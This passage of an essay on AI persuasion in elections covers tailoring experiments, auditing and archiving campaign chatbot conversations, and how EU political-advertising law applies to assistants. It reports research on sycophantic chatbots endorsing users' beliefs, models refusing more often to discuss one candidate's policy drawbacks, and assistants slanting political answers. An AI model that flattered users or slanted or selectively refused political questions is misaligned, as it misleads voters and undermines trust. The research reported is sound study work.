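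The debate format may also have contributed to the advantage of tailoring. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side, and in every condition except tailored GPT-4 they tended to finish more convinced of that side. The advantage therefore came partly from avoiding this shift, which may not occur when someone asks a campaign chatbot a question.

The number of turns also changes what "untailored" means. A single message written without personal data is the same sort of message for everybody, but in a conversation people tell the model about themselves even if the operator supplied no data. The 0.43 points measure only the value of extra data on top of that, so they do not show that responding to what people say is worthless.

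In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that their result does not rule out gains from tailoring, and say they expect future experiments to find some. The larger experiments have since found a small gain. They used models from 2025 or earlier, so tailoring might add more with a newer model that has months of a person's chat history.

These experiments all tested how to write messages for people the researchers had already recruited. Campaigns also use personal data to decide whom to contact, which can matter more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support a cause, but changed behaviour mostly among those who did. A campaign that wants signatures or turnout would therefore gain from knowing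 who already agrees with it, even if it sent everyone the same message.

### Voters who can ignore a text

The main reason to doubt that the laboratory results carry over to elections is that participants in these studies are paid to read and reply, whereas a voter can delete a campaign text in a second. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted. A shorter version of their argument, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, points out that mass persuasion is difficult, particularly reaching the intended audience.

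Persuasive conversations have little overall effect if few people take part. About 1% of people replied to the Wisconsin campaign texts. If conversations had moved them by 13 points, the average shift across everyone who got a text would have been just over a tenth of a point. Noels and colleagues describe an earlier study that found chatbots about as persuasive per person as video ads, but harder to use at scale because getting voters to engage costs money.

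The effects also fade. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Participants in the comparison with human experts answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who returned, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in spring would have little effect by a November election, though one in the last week of a campaign would have less time to fade.

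Contrary to what sceptics suggest, payment does not fully explain participants' attention in the 2025 experiments, because they earned their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. People who open ChatGPT to ask about a candidate have also chosen to have the conversation, so reach is less of an obstacle for general assistants than for campaign texts. But the models in the experiments had instructions to persuade, which general assistants usually lack.

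It is also unclear whether people will discount arguments once they know AI wrote them. The comparison with human experts cites research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, but Noels and colleagues cite a study in which labelling could reduce persuasiveness.

Another doubt is that people may only be telling researchers what they want to hear. The 2026 experiments addressed this by measuring behaviour. In two studies with a total of 14,779 participants, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask UK adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Those who talked with the persuasive AI were more likely to sign than those who had a neutral chat, by 12.8 percentage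 points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

In the comparison with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

Both experiments still paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes less effort than going to vote. The experiments also complicate the account of why AI persuades, because the conditions that changed opinions most in the petition experiments were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies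 was the best for getting signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points.

A campaign could test the effect on voters directly by randomly assigning people on its contact list to an AI agent, an ordinary text or no message, then checking the official record of who voted. To measure persuasion, it would also need to survey all three groups, including the people who ignored the texts. Counting only those who replied would repeat the weakness of the paid studies, because people willing to chat with a campaign are unusual.

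### What an auditor should check

If the number and accuracy of claims matter more than personal data, an auditor should start with complete conversations and count how many checkable claims the system makes to each person and how many of them are false. An accuracy rate alone can mislead, because a chatbot that makes 40 claims to each voter with 90% accuracy makes four false ones, while a chatbot that makes five with 80% accuracy makes only one. The auditor should also compare error rates across candidates and issues, since a model may have better information about one side.

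The auditor needs to know the exact version of the model the campaign used, because two versions of GPT-4o with the same name differed in both persuasiveness and accuracy. The auditor also has to ask whether the operator uses a reward model to choose the most persuasive of 12 drafts, since this leaves no sign in the instructions or the finished text. When a campaign wants people to act, the number of claims is a poor guide to a message's effect, so the auditor should also look at how the system asks for a signature, a donation or a vote.

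Reach matters at least as much as persuasiveness or tailoring. A highly persuasive agent that talks with 500 people may have less effect overall than a mediocre one that talks with 500,000, so the record should include how many people replied and how long they stayed in the conversation.

An audit should still cover personal data, even though using it makes messages only slightly more persuasive. The data shows whom the campaign chose to contact and whom it left out. It also helps an auditor find conflicting promises, such as a chatbot telling landlords one thing about rent limits and tenants another.

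## What would an archive store when every message is different?

An ad library can store a copy of each ad, but no single record would show what a campaign's AI agent told voters. An auditor would need the agent's configuration, a sample of complete conversations and information about who took part in them. The configuration is everything apart from the user that determines the agent's behaviour, such as the model version, the instructions and the source material.

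Two of the four assumptions behind an ad library entry are that the sponsor finishes the message in advance and that many people receive it. Neither holds for a conversation with an AI, because only one person sees the messages and that person writes some of them.

### From a fixed ad to a generated reply

Some ads already vary more than a library entry suggests. For Meta's catalogue ads, the advertiser connects a template to a list of products. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* explains that the system fills in details, such as a product's name, when it displays the ad. An archive could store the template and the list, which would let anyone rebuild every version.

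Before chatbots, political advertisers rarely tailored their wording to individuals. In the European AI & Society Fund's 2024 *Interview with Sam Jeffers from Who Targets Me*, Jeffers said that even the biggest advertisers ran variants of an ad mostly for targeting and analysis, and did not customise the content for very small groups. He expected individual messages to arrive only when people had personal AI agents that passed on messages from politicians. They arrived sooner because campaigns set up their own agents.

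A chatbot's reply has no template to rebuild it from, because it depends on what the user wrote and partly on chance. For this reason, *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) predicts that disclosure rules will be harder to enforce when sponsored text is part of a live exchange.

EU law might require an entry for every reply. The 2024 Regulation defines a political advertisement as "an instance of political advertising", and each one needs its own label and transparency notice. If every reply counts as an advertisement, an agent that sends four replies in each of 25,000 conversations produces 100,000 ads with nearly identical notices. The Regulation calls a series of linked ads under one contract a "political advertising campaign". Treating the agent as one campaign would make more sense, but somebody would still have to decide what the entry should contain.

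An archive could easily store every conversation in full. A conversation of 1,000 words takes up about six kilobytes, so 25,000 of them would fit into 150 megabytes. Making sense of so much text and protecting the people in it are harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency* addresses part of the privacy problem for ads aimed at a single person. It proposes that a platform remove the narrowest targeting criteria from an entry until the remaining description fits more than 100 people. That works for an ad because its text can stay public, but the text of a conversation may itself identify the voter.

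### Messages, conversations and claims

A single reply would be the closest record to an ad library entry. It would preserve the exact wording, and a search for "rent" would find every reply that uses the word. But many replies mean little without the question. For example, a reader who sees only "Yes, she will vote against it" can't tell what is being promised.

The voter's words also show who steered the exchange. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, quotes Nathan Rifkin, co-head of the progressive technology company Scale to Win, who warns that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things". If an archive held only the replies, an insult provoked by a prankster would look the same as one the chatbot produced unprompted.

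A complete conversation log solves this problem because it records what the voter asked, what the agent answered, and whether the agent kept pressing after the voter said no. The log should mark who wrote each message, since Mitchell reports that products such as IONCandidate hand some exchanges to campaign staff. An auditor who finds a false promise needs to know whether a person or the software wrote it. The log should also include text the voter never saw, such as notes from earlier conversations and passages the system looked up before replying.

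One log cannot show that the campaign told someone else the opposite, though, and reading many logs is slow. A partner at Vector Political told Javaid that some people talk to its agent for hours. Logs are also the most private records an archive could store.

An auditor could instead store the claims and promises the agent made. One row might read "rents; candidate will limit evictions; 3,100 conversations, mostly with tenants; 4–18 October". These rows would show conflicting promises side by side without reproducing anything the voters wrote. Software can extract claims on a large scale, as it did in the 2025 British persuasion experiments.

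Extraction loses conditions and hints, however. "She would look at limiting evictions" could enter the archive as "She will limit evictions". The rows also leave out how hard the agent pushed. Readers can detect selective emphasis only if the rows describe the audience. Tax relief for landlords and eviction limits for tenants are compatible promises, but a voter who hears about only one of them learns only half the programme.

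Storing statistics would expose individual voters least. Convos already reports voters' most common questions to its clients, so vendors can evidently count what happens in conversations. Google's *Transparency Report* is a precedent for publishing such counts. Google samples YouTube views, has reviewers check the videos, and publishes the estimated share of views that went to videos that break its rules. A campaign vendor could publish the share of conversations that contain a false claim in the same way. But reviewers count only problems defined in advance, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether the reviewers judged the conversations correctly.

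### The configuration as a substitute for the ad

The configuration resembles an ad more than any conversation does. The campaign or its vendor prepares it before the voter writes, it can serve thousands of people, and somebody is responsible for it. For the Wisconsin Supreme Court race, according to KSL, Convos used Chris Taylor's voting history and policy positions, along with election details that voters asked about. An ad library could store this material, the instructions and the model version in one entry.

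A configuration can also be the best evidence of intent. An instruction such as "If the voter is a landlord, do not mention the rent cap" would show that the omission was deliberate, which an auditor might otherwise only suspect after reading hundreds of logs. Harmless instructions are much weaker evidence that the messages were harmless, because models also make false claims without being told to.

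Campaigns will change their instructions and source material during the election, so each log has to record the version in use. The version numbers in the European Commission's ad repository offer a model for this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's proposal would also preserve earlier versions so that researchers could follow the changes.

A model's name does not reliably identify what is running. A company that sells access to someone else's model can save money by running a compressed copy. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with those of the originals.

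### Why a stored configuration does not recreate a conversation

A log may be genuine even if an auditor who has the full configuration enters the voter's questions again and gets a different answer from the one logged.

One reason messages differ is that the system normally picks each word partly at random. An operator can make it always take the most probable next word instead, but the output still varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports sending a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with this setting. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

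The cause was the amount of traffic on the server. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them up. That order changes with the number of requests the server is processing at once. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too. The researchers wrote software that keeps the order fixed, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test, the best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. According to *GYROval* (2026), companies that run models for others do not currently guarantee identical output.

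The model may also have changed since the conversation. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies change the systems behind their services without notice. OpenAI provides an identifier for its set-up, but this changes frequently. The guidelines advise researchers to archive the original outputs, and the same advice suits anyone auditing a campaign.

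Memory and live search can change a system's answers more than rounding does. A system with a stored note that a voter rents out a flat may answer her differently from a copy without the note, and a web search in December may not return the pages it found in October. The archive would have to save those notes and pages with the conversation.

Rerunning the configuration is a good way to learn how the agent usually behaves. If it makes the same promise in 300 of 1,000 runs, the promise was not a fluke. But the reruns can't show what a particular voter read.

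Checking a saved reply is easier than recreating it. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) check a reply by feeding it and the conversation into a trusted copy of the model, then calculating which token the copy would have chosen at each position with the same random numbers. They can regenerate those numbers from a short code called a seed, if the operator kept it. When the operator had used the agreed configuration, more than 98% of tokens matched, and the rest usually occurred where two or three candidates were nearly tied. A compressed model produced enough larger mismatches for the method to detect it almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

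The checker needs a copy of the model, which outsiders cannot get for the leading commercial systems. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this requirement. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint, to its model, hidden instructions and rule for picking words. It can then prove mathematically that this configuration produced a reply, without revealing the configuration. The prototype used 450 seconds of processor time to produce a proof for a model far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

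For political messages, a more serious limit than speed is that the proof tests only a random sample of the calculation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in a reply and still pass. Stricter settings are possible but cost more. The default test is enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, which is the kind of cheating Song had in mind. It is a weak safeguard for a campaign promise, because adding a single "not" can reverse one. The instructions also stay sealed, and an auditor would still have to read them to learn whether they were acceptable.

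### Twenty-five promises in 25,000 conversations

How much an auditor has to read depends on what the archive records about the voters. Suppose a campaign agent has held one conversation with each of 25,000 voters, about as many conversations as Vector Political had reported by July 2026. When rents come up, the agent normally says the candidate supports a cap on increases, but in 25 conversations it promises she will block any cap. All 25 are with members of one group of 500 voters, who own flats that they let out.

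An auditor who picks a conversation at random has a 0.1% chance of hitting one of the 25. The chance of finding at least one after reading *n* conversations is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where *p* is the share of conversations that contain the contradictory promise. The expression in brackets is the chance that a single conversation does not contain it. Raised to the power *n*, it gives the chance that none of the conversations the auditor reads contains it.

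| Where the auditor samples | Conversations read | Chance of finding at least one of the 25 |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 conversations | 60 | 6% |
| All 25,000 conversations | 1,000 | 63% |
| All 25,000 conversations | 3,000 | 95% |
| Only the 500 landlords | 60 | 95% |

Among the landlords *p* is 5%, so the auditor needs 60 conversations instead of 3,000. (The formula allows her to draw the same log twice. Without repeats, about 56 and 2,820 would be enough.) She also needs a few dozen conversations about rents from outside the group, because a promise to block a rent cap looks normal until she has read what other people were told.

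This saving depends on the auditor having a reason to look at landlords. If she had none, and instead divided all the voters into 50 groups of 500 and read 60 conversations from each, she would be back to reading 3,000. She might find a reason in the configuration, if the campaign gave the agent different instructions for one contact list, or in statistics showing that the agent brings up rents unusually often with one group.

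Audience data would help even an auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations. Her sample would contain about three of the promises, which could pass for the occasional errors that any language model makes. If each log also records the voter's group, she can see that all three came from conversations with the same group of 500 people. With 50 groups of equal size, the chance that three random errors would all fall in the same group is only 1 in 2,500.

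An archive of AI messages therefore has to store a description of the audience with the content. Meta's library lacks this link for individual ads. Age, sex and region would not be enough for the hypothetical campaign, because they do not identify landlords. The archive would need the campaign's own contact lists, or at least the criteria behind them, and the personal data the campaign gave the agent. A group of 500 is large enough to describe under the Knight Institute's 100-person rule, but a list of 40 would need a vaguer description.

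### Software that reads every log

The operator could also run a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, over all 25,000 logs. Suppose it catches 90% of the conversations with contradictory promises and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22 or 23 of the 25 conversations with contradictory promises and about 250 others, so about 11 of every 12 flags would be mistakes.

The flags are still useful to an auditor who wants to find cases. She could find nearly all of the promises by reading the 272 or so flagged conversations, whereas reading 3,000 random ones would turn up about three. But the raw count of flags would overstate how common the problem is, putting it at 1.1% of conversations, eleven times the true rate.

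Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, faces the same problem when it estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses a language model to label a daily sample. If 0.1% of views go to rule-breaking content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. Pinterest therefore concentrates on reducing false alarms and keeps checking the model against human judgements.

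Auditors who know a classifier's error rates can correct the share of conversations it flags. They subtract the false-alarm rate from that share, then divide by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the hypothetical campaign, this gives (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.1%, which matches the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this kind of correction and adds a margin of error.

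When violations are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. If the classifier's false-alarm rate were 1.1% but the auditors believed it was 1%, their corrected estimate would be 0.21%, double the true rate of violations. To measure the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, they would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations by hand, which is more than the campaign had in total.

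A better use of the classifier is to choose which conversations people read. Pinterest is more likely to sample posts with high risk scores, then gives those posts less weight so that they do not inflate the estimate. An auditor could sample logs in the same way and leave the final judgement to a human reader.

Classifiers can also miss problems because of what their designers told them to look for. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared the automated quality check on a Singapore coffee brand's ordering chatbot with a full human review of the conversations. The check caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. It did worst on problems that involved several messages, such as the chatbot placing an order without taking account of a dairy allergy the customer had just mentioned.

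Across 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote 114 comments about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts. But its scoring form had only three categories, so it recorded 113 of these comments under "brand voice", and the part of the system that raised alarms ignored the scores. The batches were small and came from one company's product, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. A political auditor could easily make the same mistake with a form that covers accuracy and politeness but has no category for conflicting promises.

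The landlords' promise would be harder to catch than the coffee chatbot's errors, because the contradiction is between separate conversations. A classifier that reads one log at a time would find a clear, polite promise to block a rent cap and nothing to flag. The 90% detection rate in the example is realistic only if the software can compare logs. To do that, it would have to extract the promises from every conversation and compare those on the same subject across the campaign's contact lists.

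## Who is the advertiser when an assistant persuades without being paid to?

An archive of AI messages needs a rule for which systems to include. Ad libraries base their rule on the sale of an ad, which also identifies a sponsor. But a general assistant can change a voter's mind about a candidate without anyone having bought anything. The EU's definition of political advertising is not limited to purchased ads, so it is a good test of how far advertising law can cover unpaid persuasion by assistants.

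### What counts as political advertising

One of the two conditions in Article 3 of Regulation (EU) 2024/900 concerns how a message is made or spread. The work must be of a kind that people normally pay for, be done in-house by an organisation, or be part of a campaign under an advertising contract.

A message from a party, candidate, office-holder or campaign organisation, or from someone acting for them, meets the other condition unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else must be "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws. The Regulation exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and editorial content unless a third party has paid specifically for it.

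The sponsor is the person "at whose request or on whose behalf" others prepare or spread the ad. The words "on whose behalf" matter for AI because a party that sets up a chatbot never requests a particular reply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900*, published on 8 October 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these definitions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Under the guidelines, a group that campaigns for a candidate is a sponsor even if the candidate knows nothing about it. An outside group like the one that texted Wisconsin voters would therefore be the sponsor of its own messages in an EU election.

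The duties to label a political ad and publish a notice about it apply only when someone provides an advertising service in return for money or benefits in kind. A post by a party's own staff on the party's own account is still a political ad, but the party does not have to label it. The limits on using personal data to target people apply in both cases.

### Campaign agents and paid ads

If a party in an EU country hires a vendor to text voters using an AI agent, the definition fits well. The messages come from a party, so nobody has to prove that they were meant to win votes. The party is the sponsor, since the agent writes on its behalf. The Regulation covers messages spread "by any means", and the guidelines mention bots as one possible means. The vendor delivers the messages for a fee, so it has to label them.

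If the party instead licenses the software and runs the agent itself, it could argue that it owes voters no label, although they would receive the same texts. The guidelines treat a post on a party's own account as in-house even when a paid agency wrote it. The Regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, also exclude private messages and phone calls from the transparency rules when no advertising service is involved. A vendor that helped prepare the messages would still have some duties, such as record-keeping.

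The company that developed the underlying model is harder to classify. The Regulation excludes purely ancillary services, such as printing and computer services, that have no direct influence on an ad's content. Unlike a printer, a language model writes all of the ad's words. But under the guidelines, it also matters whether a company offers a general service, follows its client's instructions and knows that it is contributing to political advertising. By those criteria, a company that only sells access to a model would probably be exempt, but a vendor that tunes the agent to persuade more people probably would not, because strategic decisions about an ad's effectiveness are not ancillary.

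A paid ad beneath a chatbot's answer is the easiest case. If a political party could buy one in ChatGPT, the party would be the sponsor and OpenAI the publisher. OpenAI refuses political ads, but under the guidelines a company that does so must still ask advertisers to declare whether their ads are political.

Ads from companies and charities are harder to classify, because they count as political only if someone designed them to influence a vote or a law. Under the guidelines, a telecoms operator's ad for its latest offers is commercial, even if parliament is debating telecoms rules at the time, while an association's campaign for stricter laws on food advertising is political. For borderline cases, the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), an earlier draft of the guidelines, suggested asking whether the message is purely factual,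 whether it calls for action and how close to an election it runs.

When an ad appears below a chatbot's answer, the advertiser has paid only for the ad, so its presence does not make the answer advertising. If the chatbot's provider sold a favourable mention inside the answer, the buyer would be paying for a specific message, and the provider would have to label it.

### Answers built on campaign material

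The consultancy Visigent offered a candidate in Massachusetts hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots and paid placements on websites that chatbots cite. Much of this work would probably count as political advertising under EU law. The Regulation's recitals list "promotion in rankings" as a form political advertising can take, and a firm paid to get a candidate's material into chatbots' answers does something very similar. A website that accepted money for a favourable article would lose the editorial exemption and have to label the article.

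The voter would probably not see that label. An assistant that uses the article would normally write new text, and nobody has paid its provider for that text. The Regulation exempts online intermediaries, such as hosting services, that receive no payment for the specific message. Under the guidelines, a platform's subscription fee is not such a payment. An assistant that composes its own answers may not count as an intermediary, but even then a user's monthly fee is hard to describe as payment for political advertising.

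According to the recitals, however, once someone has identified an ad as political, anyone who spreads it further should still meet the transparency requirements. This makes sense for a copied ad but is much harder to apply to two sentences an assistant has put together from a sponsored article, three news reports and a party's website. The campaign also lacks a sponsor's usual control, since it cannot decide what the assistant writes or whether the assistant uses its material at all.

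### A slant that nobody ordered

A general assistant might describe one candidate's tax plan more warmly than the other's with no campaign involved. Its answers would count as political advertising only if someone designed them to influence the vote. Under the guidelines, a message that could affect how people vote does not meet this part of the definition if nobody created it for that purpose. An experiment showing that the assistant changes votes would not be enough to bring it within the law, because the recitals rule out inferring design from a message's effects alone.

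There is no obvious sponsor either. Read literally, the law would make the voter the sponsor, since the assistant wrote the answer at the voter's request. The exemptions for opinion also fit poorly, because no individual is expressing a personal view and it is doubtful that a company has editorial responsibility for text that none of its employees read. The answer is outside the law because nobody paid for it or set out to win votes with it, not because the law protects it as speech.

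If, however, a company's owners deliberately had its assistant trained to favour a candidate they wanted to win, the answers would meet the design condition and the company would be its own sponsor. But it would be using its own staff and product, which looks like in-house activity. The closest example in the guidelines is a trade association that posts its position on a bill to its own social media account. That post is political advertising but needs no label or notice. The company might therefore not have to label the assistant's answers.

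The table sets out how the definitions seem to apply. The Court of Justice could read them differently.

| Case | Political advertising? | Sponsor | Label and notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agent | Yes | The party or group behind it | Yes if a vendor sends the messages; probably not if the party does |
| Political ad beneath an answer | Yes | The advertiser | Yes |
| Answer built on campaign material | The material, yes; the answer, probably not | The campaign, for its material | On paid articles, but not on the answer |
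| Unintended slant | No | None | No |
| Slant the provider intended | Probably | The provider | Probably not |

### Persuasive techniques in ordinary answers

The gap for unsponsored answers matters mainly if assistants influence people without being instructed to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in everyday conversations. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a question. Software then simulated the user in one of 15 styles, such as asking for advice, venting or arguing back, while one of five AI models replied. In half of the 6,000 resulting conversations, the model was told to be as persuasive as possible. In the other half, it was given only minimal instructions.

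Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, also checked the replies, including its own, for 40 persuasive techniques. Of the 7,657 replies written without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one, compared with 63.4% of 372 highly rated human replies to the same Reddit posts.

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the list of techniques is so broad that it is difficult to give anyone a reason for anything without using one. The most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. The list also includes encouragement and citing evidence. In the paper's opening example, someone with depression asks for help and the assistant mentions that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. The researchers class this as social proof, a technique that relies on what other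 people do or experience.

The audit also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The users were simulated, and Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a reply can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive. Differences in length also weaken the comparison with humans, because one technique anywhere in a reply was enough to count, and the models tended to write at length, while a Reddit comment may be a single line. The labels are less certain for the rarer techniques. Agreement between two human annotators on AI replies was 0.85 across all their labels but 0.60 when each technique counted equally, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

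When the models were instructed to persuade, framing, which means presenting an issue from a particular angle, became 18.4 percentage points more common. Encouraging users to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. Most experiments study models instructed to persuade, so the effects they measure may not carry over to an assistant's ordinary behaviour, which is different. The models also differed from one another. GPT-5 used framing more than the average, Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence, and Qwen3 appealed more to positive emotions. Poungpeth and colleagues take these differences as a sign that developers' training choices shape how a model persuades.

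### Do slanted assistants change people's choices?

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to answer this with real voters in *Hidden Persuaders*, while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. They first had 18 models vote 100 times each, and 16 chose Biden every time. They then asked the models about the candidates' policies on 45 topics. The models refused to discuss the negative effects of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for Trump's.

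Some of the lean came from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. One version of Mixtral, a French model, chose Trump in 53 of 100 votes before that training and in none afterwards.

The main experiment involved 935 registered voters, 695 of whom had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers told the models to discuss the candidates' policies but did not tell them to persuade anyone. Before and after the conversations, participants divided 100 points between the candidates to show how strongly they leaned towards each. Nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him, and 24% of neutral participants moved towards Biden. Biden's supporters hardly changed. His lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%.

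This is good evidence that a conversation with a model can shift voters even when the model has not been told to persuade them, but weaker evidence that the models' slant caused the shift. Neutral voters moved more when the replies favoured Biden more, but some participants may simply have learned things they did not know, and Potter and colleagues leave the cause open. They also warn that persuasion tends to weaken as an election approaches. The models are long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

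Researchers can test slant more directly by building it into a model. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan models moved people's policy opinions and budget allocations towards the model's side, even among people who supported the other party. The models did this mostly through framing, for example by discussing a policy in terms of security or fairness. The crowdsourced study's own experiment used agents that seemed neutral but framed budget questions around values such as fiscal conservatism. It concluded that subtle framing can shape civic judgements without false claims or open partisanship. Researchers chose the slant in both experiments, so an accidental slant in a commercial assistant may be weaker.

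The evidence is mixed on whether people can protect themselves. Participants in the Fisher experiment who recognised the bias were influenced almost as much as those who did not. But in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about economic policy and persuaded people less when they thought it was biased. A warning may therefore help, but only if someone has first found the bias.

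Users' impressions of an assistant are not a reliable guide to how much it influences them. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans took part in a study of six models, with conversations averaging ten minutes. The conversations shifted beliefs on a broad range of topics, and the overall effect did not differ significantly between models on any of the 12 topics. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, but its influence was not detectably different. The result suggests that the choice of assistant may matter less than people assume, though comparing the six models could not reveal a slant they all share.

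A model's slant can also depend on how the user words a question. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers swapped politically loaded terms while keeping the question the same, much as one person says "death tax" and another says "estate tax". The swap reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of paired questions for downloadable models and 4.2% for closed commercial ones. An assistant like this could confirm the views of both left-wing and right-wing users and still look balanced on average. That influence would be even harder to describe as a message designed to help one side.

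### Should answers count as advertising?

The argument for scrutiny is that unpaid influence can still do harm. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that small choices about which facts to present, or which perspective to emphasise, can add up to significant influence that users may not notice. Flattery makes this worse. The paper cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' beliefs almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust them more for it. It also cites research in which people resisted a chatbot's opposing views less than a human's because they saw the chatbot as less biased and less intent on persuading them. This openness can also be beneficial, since early evidence suggests that hearing the other side's case from a chatbot can reduce hostility towards that side's supporters.

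Scale adds to the concern because one change to a popular model can alter millions of private answers at once, and people outside the company have no simple way to detect the change.

Calling those answers advertising would create serious problems. If any answer that used a persuasive technique counted, practically every answer would need a label, judging by the audit's figures, and voters would soon ignore the labels. If the test were whether an answer could change a vote, it would cover a plain and accurate account of a candidate's rent policy, which many voters want. Reviewers already disagree about which Facebook ads are political. Companies might respond by refusing political questions, as Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU.

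Under the Commission's guidelines, a newspaper editorial about a bill is normally exempt from the Regulation, even though its author wants to influence readers. It would be odd to regulate an assistant's accidental slant more strictly than a columnist's deliberate one. The Regulation's recitals also state that freedom of expression includes the right to receive political information, and that any limit on it must be proportionate.

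These objections are convincing about labels, but the press comparison does not justify leaving assistants unexamined. A newspaper has a publisher who answers for the editorial, and its critics can all read and quote the same text. A private answer that changes with the user's wording has neither safeguard. It makes more sense to check whether the assistant as a whole treats comparable questions about rival candidates alike than to classify each answer. Potter and colleagues' test of refusals is a simple example, and it required neither a sponsor nor proof of anyone's intentions. The results of such tests still need careful interpretation, because two candidates with different records should not always get equally favourable answers. Potter and colleagues made a model more neutral by adjusting its internal workings, but questioned whether neutrality was the right goal.

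Advertising law is better suited to a slant that a provider creates on purpose, because the provider can then be named as the advertiser. Extending the labelling duty to all in-house political messages would cover this case, but it would also cover every post by a small party's volunteers. A narrower duty, for companies that deliberately adjust an assistant to favour one side, would be easier to defend. To enforce it, a regulator would need access to the company's instructions and training records, since the assistant's answers alone rarely prove intent.

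## Can private conversations be examined without exposing the people in them?

An auditor can find out what an AI system commonly tells people without identifying them. Finding a message that only a few people received is much harder, because most methods of protecting individuals hide whatever is rare.

### From contact lists to tailored replies

A public ad library can show an ad about hospital closures while revealing almost nothing about the people who saw it, because thousands of them saw the same words.

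Ad libraries first ran into a serious privacy problem with Custom Audiences, which let a campaign target a contact list it has uploaded. Disclosing this targeting in full would mean publishing the list. Leerssen and colleagues warned that this would expose sensitive personal data, and that anonymising the list might not work reliably. They suggested that Facebook could keep the list private and still publish the ad, any further criteria the advertiser had used to narrow the list, and figures on how the ad performed.

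Removing recipients' details from an archive protects them only if the messages themselves don't identify them. Suppose a voter texts a campaign's AI agent that she lets out the flat above the bakery and has fallen behind on the mortgage since her divorce. The agent replies that the candidate's repair allowance would help someone who owns a flat above a shop and now has only one income. Even if the archive deleted her phone number and everything she wrote, her neighbours might still recognise her from the reply and learn that she is short of money and has been asking about this candidate.

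### Political opinions in data protection law

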